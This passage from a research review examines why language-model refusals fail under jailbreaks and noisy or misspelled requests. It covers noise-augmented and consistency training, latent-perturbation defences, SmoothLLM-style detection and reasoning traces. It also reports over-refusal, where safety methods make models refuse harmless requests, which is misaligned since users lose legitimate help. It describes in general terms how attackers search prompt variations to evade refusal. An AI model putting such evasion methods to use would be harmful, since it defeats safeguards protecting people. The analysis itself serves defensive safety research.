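In the original models, refusal signals can also arise too late. In successful attacks, the signal for harm, refusal or both was weak before the reply began. With role-play and rewording attacks, both signals then became strong during the harmful reply, but the model continued anyway. This fits the shallow alignment hypothesis, and training a model to refuse partway through a reply is meant to fix this problem. The late signals may look stronger than they usually are, though, because the analysis measured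 them at the token where they peaked for each kind of attack.

Code attacks were the main exception: the models registered little harm in these requests, and HARC helped much less. *HARC* argues that training has almost nothing to strengthen when a vector is nearly perpendicular to both directions. That can't be right as stated, because a cosine changes fastest at 90 degrees, so training would pull hardest on such a vector. The training examples were probably too unlike the code attacks for the new behaviour to carry over. Ordinary fine-tuning made those attacks more successful, which also suggests that the safety data was too narrow.

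None of the four attacks used typos or rewritings. HARC might help with light typos, which seem to leave much of the harm signal in place. A heavily rewritten request that the model hasn't decoded is probably more like the code attacks.

### Training on altered requests

If narrow safety data is the cause, adding noisy examples to it should restore refusal. Such training can go wrong, as it did for the adversarially trained version of Zephyr 7B. That model had learned to refuse attacks ending in nonsense strings of 20 tokens. Vega and colleagues then added random strings of 5 to 50 characters to harmful requests, where 25 characters is about 22 tokens.

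The model became safer as the strings got longer, even somewhat beyond the length used in training, but the protection weakened when they were shorter. By contrast, image classifiers trained against distortions usually resist only distortions no stronger than those in their training.

Refusals of harmless questions also rose with the length of the string, levelling off at about 25 characters, and many used the stock refusal from the adversarial training. This suggests that, in the threshold model, the string adds to the part of the score that doesn't depend on harm. Only a long string adds enough to push a question over the cut-off for refusal, and it can do so even when the question is harmless.

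Training on noise can restore refusal without making the model better at detecting harm through the noise. Vega and colleagues suggest adding harmless requests with the same strings to the training data. *WildTeaming* found that, for reworded requests in clean text, training on harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated over-refusal.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests how over-refusal changes as a text becomes less like a passage that triggers refusal. It compares three generated versions of the passage: one with the same content in other words, one with a single element dropped, and one that can drop anything. Researchers could adapt this test to noise by adding more and more typos to harmless questions, which could show whether noise itself had become a trigger.

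Consistency training offers a way to avoid the shortcut. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it did to the clean one. Applied to noise, the model would first produce a reply $y$ to a clean request. Training would then minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the noisy version of the request. If the model refused the clean request, it learns to refuse the noisy one. If it answered, it learns to answer. With both kinds in the training data, noise gives no clue about whether to refuse, so the model has to use the meaning.

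*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks. It describes lost refusal as a failure of invariance, meaning that the response changes with the form of a request even when the harmful intent stays the same. A teacher model receives the direct request and a student model receives the altered one. The jailbreak training set contained 100 harmful requests and their altered versions, which used role play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings rather than misspellings. It included no harmless requests altered in the same way, so a student could still learn to refuse any request framed that way.

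Another approach disturbs the model's internal vectors instead of the text. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) found that small shifts in these vectors could bring back unsafe replies in safety-trained models. Fine-tuning with controlled disturbances made the models more robust without reducing their general abilities. This method wouldn't require developers to list every possible typo. But a typo doesn't move the vectors in a random direction, so training against general disturbances may not protect enough against typos.

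When only the tokens have changed, the fix is much simpler. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) proposes turning the input back into text and splitting it again in the standard way, which removes the odd splits if no information is lost. This can't help with a typo, because the standard way of splitting "ptatoeos" already breaks up the word. *Adversarial Tokenization* also argues that the deeper problem is how little data is used in safety training, and suggests including safety in pretraining.

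No published study seems to have tested noisy safety data directly. Researchers could do so by training one model on clean harmful and harmless requests and another on the same requests plus noisy copies of both, then measuring the harm gap on kinds of noise that neither model had seen. If the second model had a much larger gap, and read the noisy text no better than the first, narrow safety data would be the likely cause of the failure to refuse.

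### Why can extra noise bring refusal back?

Vega and colleagues found that noise removes some refusals, yet several defences add noise to restore them. SmoothLLM (Robey and colleagues, 2023) makes random character changes to copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the results. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) disturbs the vectors of individual tokens instead. The method searches for a disturbance that makes the model refuse and, if it finds one, treats the prompt as an attack.

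Noise can lower or raise the chance of refusal, depending on whether the model refuses the original prompt. Suppose a model refuses 90% of all slight variations of a harmful request. If it refuses the clean version, adding noise lowers the chance of refusal from 100% to 90%. An attack prompt is one of the 10% that the model doesn't refuse, which someone found by searching, so adding the same noise raises the chance of refusal from 0% to 90%.

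Repeated tries then help both attackers and defenders. With 25 independent variations, an attacker has a 93% chance of finding at least one that the model doesn't refuse ($1-0.9^{25}$), while a defender is almost certain to find at least one that it refuses. The model almost never refuses a plainly harmless request, so the defender can repeat the test many times with few false alarms.

The results broadly fit this account. In Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, Lin and colleagues detected at least 87% of the successful prompts from four attack methods, and 52% to 68% of those from the strongest method. They wrongly flagged no more than 2% of ordinary harmless prompts. In their comparison, SmoothLLM reduced general helpfulness much more, lowering Qwen's score on the AlpacaEval test from 68.7 to 17.2.

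But the new method has drawbacks too. It accepts a prompt only after the whole search has failed to produce a refusal, so harmless prompts require the most computation. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary tasks in clean text, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for misspelled prompts or for harmless ones that look dangerous.

Lin and colleagues also found that as they strengthened the disturbance, refusals alternated with unchanged replies. This suggests that attack prompts lie close to an irregular boundary between refusing and answering. Disturbing the last token worked better than disturbing the most harmful words, so the method probably doesn't work by making those words more noticeable.

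The disturbances were more effective in some directions than in others. Many of the successful ones moved a token's vector close to that of one of a few other tokens, most often "aquarium" in Qwen. Some changes seem to favour refusal more than others, and the simple 90% model doesn't account for this.

We can learn little about accidental noise from this remedy, because nobody has selected an ordinary typo for its ability to avoid refusal. Extra noise should often restore refusal for the few noisy copies that avoided it in Vega and colleagues' test. It is unlikely to help with Leetspeak that a model already misreads, because it would make the request even harder to decode.

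### Reasoning before the reply

A model with a thinking trace could also check a request against a written policy before replying. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training meant to encourage this, in which models learn the text of safety rules and practise reasoning about them before they answer. In an example from the paper, reproduced by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, a user tries to get past the model's safeguards with an encoded request.

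According to the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI's o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 at both refusing harmful requests and allowing appropriate ones in the company's tests. The tests don't show whether the improvement came from the written rules, the reasoning or better general abilities, or how much of it applied to noisy text.

Later work on open models gives reasons to doubt that reasoning itself has much effect on refusal. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four reasoning models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. A probe on the vector at the first thinking token predicted whether the model would end up refusing, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Turning thinking on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70%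 to 97% of requests, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Even when a model's decision to refuse or comply is predictable, changing its reasoning trace can reverse it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. Reblitz-Richardson also reversed many of gpt-oss-20b's decisions by inserting new reasoning. But the reasoning that models write themselves seldom changes the outcome.

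Ri and colleagues also tested nine methods meant to improve safety reasoning, three of which are in the table. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safety reasoning, RAPO rewards reasoning that matches the level of risk, and SafePath adds a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning trace.

| Model | Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 13.1% | 6.0% |
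| Qwen3 8B | ThinkSafe | 69.1% | 44.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | None | 29.4% | 21.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | RAPO | 82.3% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | None | 52.7% | 38.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | SafePath | 68.1% | 71.9% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that such methods mainly make models refuse more of everything. This is clearly true of SafePath in Phi-4, which refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The conclusion fits RAPO less well. In the bell-curve model, lowering Olmo's cut-off until it refused 49.9% of harmless requests would raise its refusal of harmful ones to about 60%. The actual figure with RAPO was 82%, so RAPO seems to have also improved Olmo's separation of harmful from harmless requests. For ThinkSafe, the same calculation predicts 62% and the actual figure was 69%, which suggests a much smaller improvement. The harmful and harmless requests came from separate collections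 of difficult prompts, so the differences between their refusal rates aren't true harm gaps.

Reasoning might matter more when requests are noisy. If a model hasn't decoded a request by the first thinking token, its activation vector at that token can't contain much information about the specific harm. Writing out a clean version of the request in the reasoning trace could then give the model the information it needs to refuse. This wouldn't guarantee refusal, since Yong and Bach found that reasoning models sometimes recognise harm and then justify answering anyway.

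Ri and colleagues did not compare clean and noisy versions of the same requests. Running both versions with thinking turned on and off would show whether thinking helps more when the text is hard to read. The thinking traces would also show whether refusals return mainly when the model restores the request correctly, or whenever it detects that the text is strange.
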